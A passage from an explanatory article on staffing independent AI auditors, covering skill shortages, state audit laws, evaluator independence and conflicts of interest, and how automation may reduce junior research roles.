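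Some of the missing skills come from outside AI safety. In one recent analysis, nearly half the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, which few of the fellowships teach. According to guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, auditors also need experts in privacy, mental health and physical safety, and should examine the incentives inside a company. People in other professions already have these skills and could learn what they need to know about AI safety in a year or two.

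The Illinois audits are the easiest to staff, since they compare a company's conduct with its published promises and don't begin until 2028. Massachusetts would need experienced testers much sooner. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were writing a bill under which the government would do some of the work until there were enough private auditors.

### Independent of whom?

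The evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the agency that would give them the best rating, and AI companies could do the same with auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

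A common fund would not help with access. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with such evaluators. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, and an evaluator who can't talk freely to staff will miss things.

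The personal ties are harder to remove. More than 200 people from MATS work at AI companies, government institutes and evaluators such as METR and Apollo, so auditors may have trained beside the people they audit. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind serve as MATS mentors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't prove that anyone has softened a report, and people without them would often know too little to write one.

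*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism. They suspect these evaluators of exaggerating the danger, whereas Bauer-Kahan fears that evaluators play it down. Recruiting from one movement was cheap and quick when few others cared about the subject, but it now gives companies and politicians a reason to dismiss findings they dislike. Hiring more experienced people from other professions would make findings harder to dismiss on these grounds and ease the shortage of senior staff.

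### Training people while research is becoming automated

AI may also do much of the work that the fellowships teach. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. They thought AI tools helped experienced engineers more than beginners, because experienced engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed, while beginners tended to accept it. They expected more demand for people who can choose good research questions, direct AI systems and deal with governments.

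These are guesses by busy managers. When a reader asked how well the report's 2024 edition had held up, its author replied that MATS had not formally checked. But if the guesses are even roughly right, long training is a poor choice for now. Somebody who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, when the junior jobs may have gone. A short fellowship could leave time for a year or more of practice before the first Illinois audits. Retraining an experienced security engineer looks better than either.

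If the same forecast is right, organisations that stop hiring beginners will eventually run out of senior staff, which could become a problem in the 2030s. This matters only if people still have to check AI systems. In auditing they probably will, because the most capable tool for examining a company's AI may be that company's own AI, and someone independent has to decide whether to believe its findings.
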